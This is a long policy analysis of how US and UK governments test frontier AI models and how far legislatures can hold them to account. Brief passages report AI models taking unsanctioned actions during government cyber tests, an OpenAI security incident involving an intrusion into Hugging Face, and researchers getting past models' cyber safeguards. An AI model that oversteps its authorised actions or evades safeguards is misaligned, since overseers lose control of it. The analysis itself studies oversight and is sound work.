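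Some officials saw the halt as a contest for control. They thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and they resented Cairncross's growing influence. The White House had already pushed out a CAISI director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. When asked about the tensions, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said the entire administration was "working closely together".

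Publication has since resumed, at least in part. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in line with the president's preference for the term "super intelligence". Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported halt. The centre is also taking comments on draft guidance for uplift studies until February 2027, according to NIST. These publications do not show that the public will learn how American companies' unreleased products performed, because methods and Chinese models are much less sensitive subjects.

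According to its current description, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Because this work is unclassified, the centre is the agency best placed to explain its work to the public. It remains industry's main contact for testing, but under the order the NSA decides which models are covered. The centre has only about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press.

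### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after the order promised a voluntary process, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export-control directive. It required the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5, its new model for general use, and Mythos 5, the restricted version. The letter, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes, applied even to foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

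Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the directive. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The directive followed reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to perform cyber tasks that its safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same tasks and that defenders routinely did them. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. The government did not publicly identify a specific threat.

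A senior White House official, speaking anonymously to Politico, described the directive as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". If that is accurate, officials tried persuasion first and, when it failed, used the fastest legal tool they had. The episode shows that the executive can move quickly, but it is weaker evidence for government testing, since the reported warning came from Amazon and not from CAISI, which had an agreement to test Anthropic's models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold.

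The directive lasted 19 days. In the letter that ended it on 1 July, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look proactively for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would go only to approved American organisations. These conditions may well be sensible, but Anthropic and the government negotiated them privately, so another developer could not tell from them what it would have to do to avoid a similar directive.

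The government's other dealings with Anthropic made the motives for the directive harder to judge. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic had challenged it in court. An observer could reasonably see the directive as a response to a real danger, part of this dispute, or both.

OpenAI was the next company to change its plans. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

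Officials were approving early users of AI models before they had finished the White House framework for doing so. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes a government index of withheld documents, including 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could receive a covered model before release. The earliest message is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the date on the framework. The index does not identify the models.

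### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. On 4 August officials went over it with invited companies. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House would not release it publicly. The order does not require publication (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Semafor reported that some in industry feared that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Officials also told the invited companies about plans for a public event to promote the framework.

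The press has reported a few of the framework's terms. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. They wanted to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference, and the White House agreed. Developers run such tests all the time, so the concession may be harmless, but a congressional committee cannot judge that without seeing how the framework defines them. The companies that the framework covers also had a say in its terms when most of Congress had not seen them.

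The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). These include the strongest Chinese models, such as Kimi K3, whose developers were never likely to submit them to Washington. A lobbyist quoted by Axios said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models. Still, if an open model matches a covered model's hacking ability, holding back the covered model for a month protects defenders much less.

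In early September Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". That is a thin account of testing for a model that OpenAI itself rated Critical for cyber capability. Neither the companies nor the administration has to publish results, or even say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public assurance about Astra's American review came from OpenAI itself, whereas in Britain a minister has at least vouched publicly for AISI's testing.

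On 29 September Trump and the leaders of eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that each company agreed to maintain internal controls, have an internal team check them, hire an independent external auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports. This closely resembles the internal audit structure that Jonas Schuett recommended in 2023. RedState, a conservative outlet that supports the administration's approach, notes that the accord does not specify what standards the auditors should apply. None of the four commitments requires reporting to Congress or the public. The executive's assurance therefore rests partly on the companies' own controls, some of which have already failed at least once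 without anyone noticing for months.

### Checks inside the executive

Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency design the process together, and they must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. The NSA director must also consult several officials before deciding which models are covered, but the order does not name Commerce among them. Agencies with different interests can catch one another's mistakes. For example, a security agency may worry most about hackers, while White House advisers such as David Sacks have warned that heavy testing could slow innovation. However, all these agencies answer to the same president, and the dispute over CAISI ended for a while with one of them silencing another.

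Government lawyers are a second check. According to Bot Mutiny, the index includes a 24 May draft of the executive order, with discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel about legal authorities. The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive on what the law allows. The government cited this draft as its record of the legal basis for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Lawyers evidently considered the question, but the draft is older than the signed order, the directive and the framework, and nobody outside the government can read the advice.

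Inspectors general come closest to what Bovens would call a forum. Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security and the NSA each have one by law, and they can open audits on their own initiative and report to both Congress and the agency head. The secretaries of the Treasury and Homeland Security can block an inquiry on national security grounds, but Congress must then be told why. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which received the customer lists behind the trusted-partner decisions, is part of the Executive Office of the President and has no inspector general. The June order mentions no inspector general and requires no report to Congress.

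Company employees could also report careless or unfair reviews. But a commentator quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* points out that most employees have no security clearance. They may not know the government's criteria, in which case they could not tell whether a decision followed them.

### What Congress has asked for

In a letter on 13 May, before the order existed, members of Congress asked Cairncross to work with industry on a plan for the many software flaws that AI would find, and to give trusted defenders controlled access to the models that find them (Rep. Latta's office, 2026). GOLD EAGLE and the trusted-partner scheme do much of what they requested, so the executive can fairly say it responded to a concern raised in the House.

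Requests for information about the framework have been less successful. On 3 August, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to senior officials asking for a public framework. According to Campus Technology, they asked how the government would decide that a model was a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal or fix a problem. They also argued that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models.

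The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Allowing an annex made it harder to refuse on grounds of sensitivity. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, routinely handles classified material. The deadline was 2 September. About a week later, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework or indicated when it might, and TechRadar described Congress that month as "in the dark". Officials may have briefed some members privately, but the rest of Congress still had no public text to debate.

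The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Several bills would give CAISI a basis in law.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics on the left and the right argue that the administration has created a licensing system while denying that it has one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that officials were concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made much the same charge on 26 June, before the framework was finished, and cited the action against Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6.

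Adam Conner makes the argument in most detail in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner does not think any single step created a licensing system. But the government took one company's model off the market, and two weeks later a competitor limited its own launch on request and then waited for approval. A company that saw this will find it hard to treat the next request as optional. Conner also worries that the government could secretly give one political party early access as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

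The administration's reply rests mainly on the text of the order. Section 3(c) rules out reading the order as a licensing requirement, no company has to apply, and the White House calls the framework voluntary. Kristian Stout, in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, credits the order with treating AI as a security issue without requiring "a federal permission slip" for every model. But Stout too warns that the process could become gatekeeping that favours established companies.

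The disclaimer proves less than it seems to, because the administration gave up nothing by making it. A legal analysis published by Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory system by this order, which invokes no statute that would allow one. The directive against Anthropic, however, did draw on a statute. Its reference to "emerging and foundational technologies" comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so the complaint that this is licensing without any statute is slightly overstated. A more accurate complaint is that the executive used a law Congress passed about exports in a way that also took a product away from American customers. The act also exempts most such decisions from the usual rules on public notice and court review, which leaves a company few ways to contest one quickly.

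The case of GPT-5.6 is harder to interpret. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, and it might have agreed even without the example of Fable 5. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview in April without being ordered to. But OpenAI said it had planned an open launch and changed its plan because the government asked, which is roughly how a licence works in practice. The "last resort" remark also supports the critics more than the administration. It suggests that Anthropic lost the use of its models because it did not cooperate in the way officials wanted, and a company that can expect this treatment has good reason to agree to the government's requests.

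Conner accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate, and that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. Conner would make that power subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The administration might find such conditions useful, because while its criteria stay secret, it cannot convincingly show a sceptic that it treated Anthropic as it would have treated anyone else.

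## How British ministers answer to Parliament for a voluntary testing institute

Britain also tests models by voluntary agreement, and its ministers also vouch for results without disclosing them. But they have to answer to Members of Parliament (MPs), who can question the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about AISI in writing or in person and ask follow-up questions. The answers go on the public record. Exchanges between MPs and ministers since 2024 show how much a legislature can learn about confidential testing when no law requires anyone to inform it.

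### Who answers for AISI

AISI is part of the government, and no act of Parliament set it up or gives it powers. It began in the science department and by autumn 2026 belonged to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in October 2026 that AISI does not certify, approve or reject models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). When MPs at the same hearing asked whether the whole regime was voluntary, Cat Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, said that for the moment it was.

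The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that ministers planned to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, largely independent of ministers. But in July 2025, when an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, at the point where people use them.

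Ministers set up AISI by their own decision and can change it the same way. On 14 February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. If an act had fixed AISI's name and purpose, Kyle would have needed Parliament's agreement to change them.

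In Bovens's terms, the minister is the actor and Parliament is the forum. The advantage is that MPs can hold one named person responsible, whereas in the United States several agencies share the work. However, the minister does not run the tests and cannot promise that any will happen, because the companies decide whether to supply the models.

### What Parliament can use

Any MP can send a minister a written question with little effort. The answer is public and usually arrives within a couple of weeks. If the minister declines to give the information, the MP can do little except ask again or try to get it another way.

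Select committees can go further by calling witnesses, asking for documents and publishing reports, to which the government is expected to reply. Officials who appear before them speak on behalf of ministers, so de Zoete can explain how AISI works but cannot commit the government to a new policy. If a minister refuses to hand over a document, a committee generally needs a vote of the House of Commons to compel its release, and the government usually has a majority there.

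It is also unclear which committee should take the lead. The Business and Trade Committee, now the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has pressed AISI hardest, but its remit, as it states in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), is to examine the business department and its associated bodies, and AISI sits in the Cabinet Office. Narayan holds a post in both departments, which makes the overlap easier to manage. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee has also been asking about AISI since 2024.

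The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, has a legal right to see departments' records, so it could probably read AISI files that ministers would not give a committee. It cannot legally question the merits of government policy. It could examine whether AISI spends its money well, but not whether testing should be voluntary.

Audit is also slow. The Public Accounts Committee, which takes up the NAO's findings, has been following up its recommendations on how departments use AI themselves. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), the science department had by May moved most of its deadlines from early 2026 to the autumn or later, a delay long enough for a new frontier model to appear and be replaced.

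Parliament also approves AISI's funding. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government announced another £120 million for AISI in October 2026. MPs mostly vote on totals for whole departments, and ministers often combine AISI's funding with other spending in the figures they give. For example, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives a figure of £500 million that covers frontier testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Most of AISI's critics in Parliament want it to do more, so refusing the money would make little sense as a way to demand better testing.

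### Two years of asking which models AISI tested

On 17 April 2024 Greg Clark, then chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked whether AISI had been able to access the models developers were about to release, and whether developers had made the changes AISI requested. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, would not discuss specific models because this was "highly commercially sensitive information", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024). On the changes, Donelan said only that the government expected developers to act where AISI found risks.

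Clark's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sought answers again the following month. Its report expressed concern at suggestions that AISI had been unable to test unreleased models, and asked the government to confirm which ones AISI had tested, Computer Weekly reported. The committee also wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access, contrary to the agreement at Bletchley Park, and to report the developer's reasons.

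In January 2026 ministers were still not saying which models AISI had tested or could access. An MP noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities, though AISI aims to publish results where possible. In February, in *Grok* (2026), Narayan used almost the same words when an MP asked whether AISI had assessed xAI's chatbot before its launch.

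Commercial sensitivity is a good reason not to reveal that an unannounced model exists. It is a weaker reason not to say whether AISI tested Grok, which was already on the market. It is weaker still as a reason not to disclose companies' refusals to give access, which the 2024 committee asked about. A company that refused has no test results to protect, and silence mainly spares it embarrassment.

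MPs instead received totals of the models tested. Narayan said in October 2025 that AISI had tested over 30 models since it opened (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). An April 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the same figure. Both statements can be true, but an MP who compared them would learn nothing about AISI's work in the six months between them.

Ministers spoke much more readily about Anthropic's Mythos models. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, sent in April 2026, reported AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament in May that AISI had worked with Anthropic before the company deployed Mythos. On 16 June another minister told the Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that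 had both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The US directive that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had come four days earlier, and peers were worried about Britain's dependence on American technology.

The government could say it was being consistent, because Anthropic had already disclosed AISI's involvement and xAI had not. If that is the rule, companies decide what ministers tell Parliament about a public body's work. The other explanation is that ministers name models when doing so makes AISI look good. Neither explanation matches the written answers, which describe a judgement about sensitivity.

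### Narayan's evidence in February and July

On 25 February 2026 Narayan appeared before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses. Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out that Britain does not require prior approval for AI as it does for medicines. Narayan replied that regulators mostly check compliance after release and that AISI adds an assessment beforehand, according to the uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Chakrabarti later noted that three regulators had told the committee they could not approve or reject a new AI product. AISI cannot do so either, so the assessment Narayan described has effect only if the developer agrees to act on it.

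Chi Onwurah, now chair of the science committee, attended as a guest and raised a December 2025 report in which testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. She asked whether the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. Narayan said that AISI's access to unreleased models was "unparalleled globally" and that there was no reason to think its design needed reform, but promised to keep this under review.

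The Business and Trade Committee questioned Narayan in more detail on 8 July. The Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard began by saying, wrongly, that AISI was not testing any of the leading models, since it had no power to demand them. The committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), records Narayan's reply that AISI had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. For two of those companies, this was close to the information Narayan had refused to give in January.

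Maynard then raised two better-founded points. AISI had been unable to verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and it had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models, pointed out that its evaluations were in the "safety cards", and offered to send the committee more detail. The developers publish those cards, so the minister was defending a public institute's work by referring MPs to documents from the companies whose models it had tested.

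Narayan argued on practical grounds for leaving AISI without legal powers. None of the three companies trains its models in Britain or is incorporated there. Narayan knew of no country outside the United States that had obtained pre-release access by law. Britain had obtained it, Narayan said, through "capability, not statute", because AISI was good enough for the companies to want to work with it. Narayan said any change had to be judged against that success, but did not rule out a statute and called Britain's access "very tenuous".

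Maynard asked whether the government could stop a model's release. Narayan said it could not, nor could it stop capable Chinese models from spreading. Narayan offered the reassurance that Britain had "a first look at the models well before deployment". Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving Britain that early look.

Neither committee spent much time on AISI. In July, a panel of three ministers took 43 questions, about six of them on AISI. In February it came up mainly in one exchange with Onwurah, which the chair cut short. Maynard moved on to a government report on AI's possible existential risks without taking up the offer of more detail. Ministers do not need to be evasive to get through sessions like these, because the subject changes after two or three questions.

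### The committee waits to meet AISI

The Business and Trade Committee had also asked in July to meet AISI itself. AISI did not confirm the request until early September, and the date it proposed fell in the recess for party conferences, when MPs would be away. On 7 September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" and asked for a date in a sitting week.

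The letter seems to have worked. LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI* reported that by 15 September the committee had called AISI to give evidence on 13 October, and AISI appeared in public that day. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it sat on the last of three panels, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four companies. The delay may have been just poor scheduling. But while the committee waited, AISI disclosed that some of its own tests had gone wrong, and Anthropic released a model that AISI had not seen.

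### How Parliament learned that AISI had lost access

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a restricted group of approved partners. The Financial Times broke the news that AISI had not tested it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The Cabinet Office neither confirmed nor denied the report to ITPro, but said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra "only last week". Narayan had refused to give MPs that kind of detail in January.

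On 9 September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions, the weekly session in which MPs question the prime minister. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed that AI posed risks to national security, added that it could also help keep the country safe, and invited MPs of all parties to join the discussion. The answer LBC quoted did not address whether AISI had lost access.

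In the official confirmation, a reply to Byrne that ITPro quoted later that month, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* also quoted this passage. From this, Parliament learned that Anthropic had not singled out AISI, but not why organisations outside the United States had no access.

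The minister also wrote to Byrne on 23 September, welcoming the committee's scrutiny and enclosing an article by Narayan in the Times on the government's approach to regulation (Narayan, 2026). Narayan did not mention Mythos 5.1 or AISI's access. Byrne had asked about regulation, so Narayan was not refusing to answer, but the minister could have used the letter to tell the committee about something it plainly wanted to know.

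A likely explanation emerged two days later, when ITPro, citing Politico, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's anonymous sources included a senior administration official. If they were right, AISI had lost access because a foreign government had requested it, under arrangements that neither Parliament nor Congress could read.

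In a speech in London on 12 October, Narayan gave an assurance that AISI was testing the latest models. According to The Tribune, Narayan said the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the companies to "retain access". Press reports suggested that the UK had regained access rather than retained it. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cited a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its position after Narayan lobbied it. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. When reporters asked how secure the access was, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

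Parliament heard about the loss from a newspaper, the reason for it from anonymous American sources, and the recovery from a speech given outside Parliament. Its own contribution was de Zoete's letter, which put one important fact on the record. Ministers had a reason to keep quiet, because they were negotiating with Washington and a public complaint might have made agreement harder. Their approach seems to have worked. But in the meantime Narayan's July assurance about a first look had become unreliable, and no rule required anyone to tell the committee that had received it.

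Byrne's committee met the day after the speech and got some public commitments from the companies. OpenAI's representative, Tom Duff Gordon, said the company would immediately investigate a warning from AISI or the security services, and could halt a model's training or release. Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said it would withdraw a model if one of these bodies presented convincing evidence of danger. Both added that their companies do not always control models that other companies host, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. MPs can quote these promises back to the companies, but each company would decide for itself whether the evidence was convincing. In its November report, the committee listed the lack of a statutory power to obtain models among ten gaps it wanted a bill to fill.

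### What AISI and the government chose to publish

Despite ministers' refusals, AISI publishes a good deal itself. In April it published an evaluation that named the model, Mythos Preview, and gave the method and result. Ministers then used AISI's work in their letter to business leaders, warning that AISI now thought frontier cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with eight previously. MPs can question a minister about a finding like that without seeing anything secret.

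On 4 August 2026 AISI also disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions in its cyber tests, and its report admitted AISI's own part in what went wrong. It had changed its testing procedures as a result, and said the incident pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). AISI has no founding statute that could have required the disclosure.

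However, disclosure did not lead straight to scrutiny. A month later, Onwurah wrote to Narayan on behalf of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what the government thought of OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face, what reporting rules applied to such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She did not ask about AISI's own incident, although that was the one for which Narayan was directly answerable. Other MPs may have raised it, but the letter illustrates Bovens's point that transparency alone is not enough.

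In late November AISI wrote to Prime Minister Burnham about the growing risks from AI. On 30 November he read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs, and asked AISI to publish it that afternoon. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that AISI was "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

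This time MPs heard AISI's view within days, from the person it had advised, and could ask about it at once. But the passages Burnham read out were about where AI is heading, not how any particular model had performed or what its developer had done about it. They also supported a policy he announced at the same hearing, an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. An AISI letter that embarrassed the government might have stayed private, and Parliament might not have known it existed.

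### How strong the reasons for discretion are

The best argument for discretion is that it helps AISI make models safer. Narayan told an MP in March 2026 that AISI had found a large number of vulnerabilities which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed before release (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI can do this only if companies give it unfinished products and speak frankly about their weaknesses. If they expected every conversation to appear in Hansard, Parliament's official record, they might send AISI less, or send it later. AISI cannot compel them to cooperate, so giving the public more information about the testing could make the testing worse.

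How likely companies are to react badly depends on what ministers disclose. Details of an unfixed vulnerability could help an attacker, and the name of an unannounced model could help a competitor. Disclosing that AISI tested a model already on sale would do neither. The record since April gives some reason to doubt that companies would react badly to modest disclosures. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview, and Anthropic still gave it Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release. When AISI did lose access, the reported cause was a request from Washington, and nothing suggests that British openness played any part. These are only a few cases, and they mostly involve one company, which may have been happy with what AISI published.

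The government could therefore probably meet most of the 2024 committee's request with few drawbacks. Once a model is on the market, ministers could tell Parliament whether AISI was offered it, how long AISI had to test it, and whether anyone checked the developer's fixes. They have already said whether AISI was offered Mythos, Fable, Astra and Mythos 5.1, answering for one model at a time, but they have not done so for Grok.

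## The case for statute and the bills now proposed

A minister who began making these disclosures could stop as soon as they became inconvenient. The case for statute is that a law would still bind ministers and companies at that point.

Access is the clearest example. Anthropic broke no rule when it released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access. Parliament could require access by law and set fines for companies that refuse. That requirement would be harder to enforce in Britain than in the United States, because the leading developers are American. A British regulator could keep an untested model off the British market, but it would struggle to make Anthropic hand over a model that the White House had asked the company to withhold.

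A law can also specify who decides and on what grounds. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* that the June directive against Anthropic showed how uncertain governments and developers are without a clear statutory framework. A dedicated statute could require officials to give written reasons, limit how long a restriction lasts and let the company appeal. This would protect the company and leave a record that legislators can examine.

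Laws usually outlast ministers' decisions, too. Peter Kyle changed AISI's name and focus without asking Parliament, and White House officials did not ask Congress before telling CAISI to stop publishing. A later legislature can repeal a testing law, but it has to do so in public and by a vote.

A statutory reporting duty with fixed dates would also give legislators a right to information, even when it embarrassed the government. MPs learned from a newspaper that AISI had not seen Mythos 5.1.

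### Four functions of a testing statute

Passing a law does not secure all of this automatically. A testing statute can do four separate things:

1. Oblige developers to submit to tests or audits.
2. Establish the tester, with a legal purpose, a budget and staff.
3. Set the secrecy rules, including what developers and officials may withhold, from whom, and who can challenge them.
4. Require reports to the legislature.

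Many bills do only one or two of these. A legislature can establish a tester without requiring any developer to give it access. It can also require companies to undergo excellent tests and still learn nothing about the results.

### Two British committees ask for a bill

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had questioned Narayan in February, published its report in September 2026. According to the committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, British law mostly applies when someone uses an AI system, which leaves users responsible rather than designers. Regulators cannot test a system before release or block one that poses an unacceptable risk.

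The committee wants a bill that sets stricter requirements for riskier uses of AI. Parliament would ban some uses outright, such as subliminal techniques. Other systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need prior approval, and Baroness Chakrabarti had found in February that the power to require it was missing. A single independent statutory body would write codes of practice, monitor harms and punish wrongdoing.

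Most of this goes well beyond testing frontier models. The committee was also concerned with privacy, discrimination and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. It considered loss of control too, and Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes that the committee cited OpenAI's July security incident as evidence. But its summary does not specify what the new body would tell Parliament about the models it examined.

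The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee looked more closely at frontier models in *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*, its November report. Developers had assured the committee that they would not release unsafe models. The committee found that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. It asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, to deal with ten weaknesses that SCL, a British society for technology law, lists in its summary:

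1. Britain has not defined unacceptable harms or risk thresholds.
2. No public body has a statutory power to obtain models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment are insufficient.
5. Developers can deploy high-risk systems without a mandatory safety assessment that outsiders have scrutinised.
6. Companies have no duty to report incidents and near misses.
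7. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for models whose release nobody can reverse.
9. Liability rules and routes to redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee would have ministers, who answer to Parliament, decide how much risk society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services. Developers would need a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially.

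Keeping the regulator separate from AISI has advantages. A body that ran a test and then enforced the result would be judging its own work, and AISI's August incident showed that AISI's work can go wrong. Separation would also make it clearer whom MPs should question. They could ask the minister why the limit is where it is, AISI what it found, and the regulator what it did. The risk is that each of the three may blame the others, which is Bovens's problem of many hands.

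The committee argues that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence, and who acts when a developer breaches them. But none of the ten weaknesses, as SCL summarises them, concerns what Parliament should receive or how to handle confidential results. A bill that fixed all ten could still leave MPs dependent on what the minister and the regulator chose to tell them.

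### The British government wants an international agreement first

Since Narayan defended AISI's voluntary access in July, the government has accepted more of the critics' account of the problem, but not their solution. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes four safeguards Burnham proposed on 30 November: humans should be able to spot problems in AI systems and intervene; developers should disclose risks and report incidents; independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks; and AI should benefit the public.

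The proposals on incident reporting and independent assessment overlap with the committee's list, so the two sides disagree mainly about how and when to act. Burnham wants other governments to agree to the safeguards at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Business Quarter reported in December that he had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British bill. In the meantime he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and AISI will propose international technical standards.

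An international agreement could bind the governments of the countries where companies build the models, which a British law cannot do. However, it would come a year from now at the earliest, and Britain would still need a way to enforce it. The business committee supports an international convention but insists that negotiating one must not delay safeguards at home.

Backbenchers have tried to legislate sooner. An Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is the latest in a series of private members' bills on AI, according to Mondaq. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

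### American bills that would make CAISI permanent

Several of the bills in Congress deal mainly with CAISI, which does the testing. Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out, so an administration can reshape it at will.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), introduced on 18 June, would write the centre into law. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to 0 a week later. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's current funding but about a quarter of AISI's. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift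 a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation, although the administration has since given it a different name. A law that gave the center a legal name and a budget would not have prevented the order to stop publishing unless it also contained a duty to publish.

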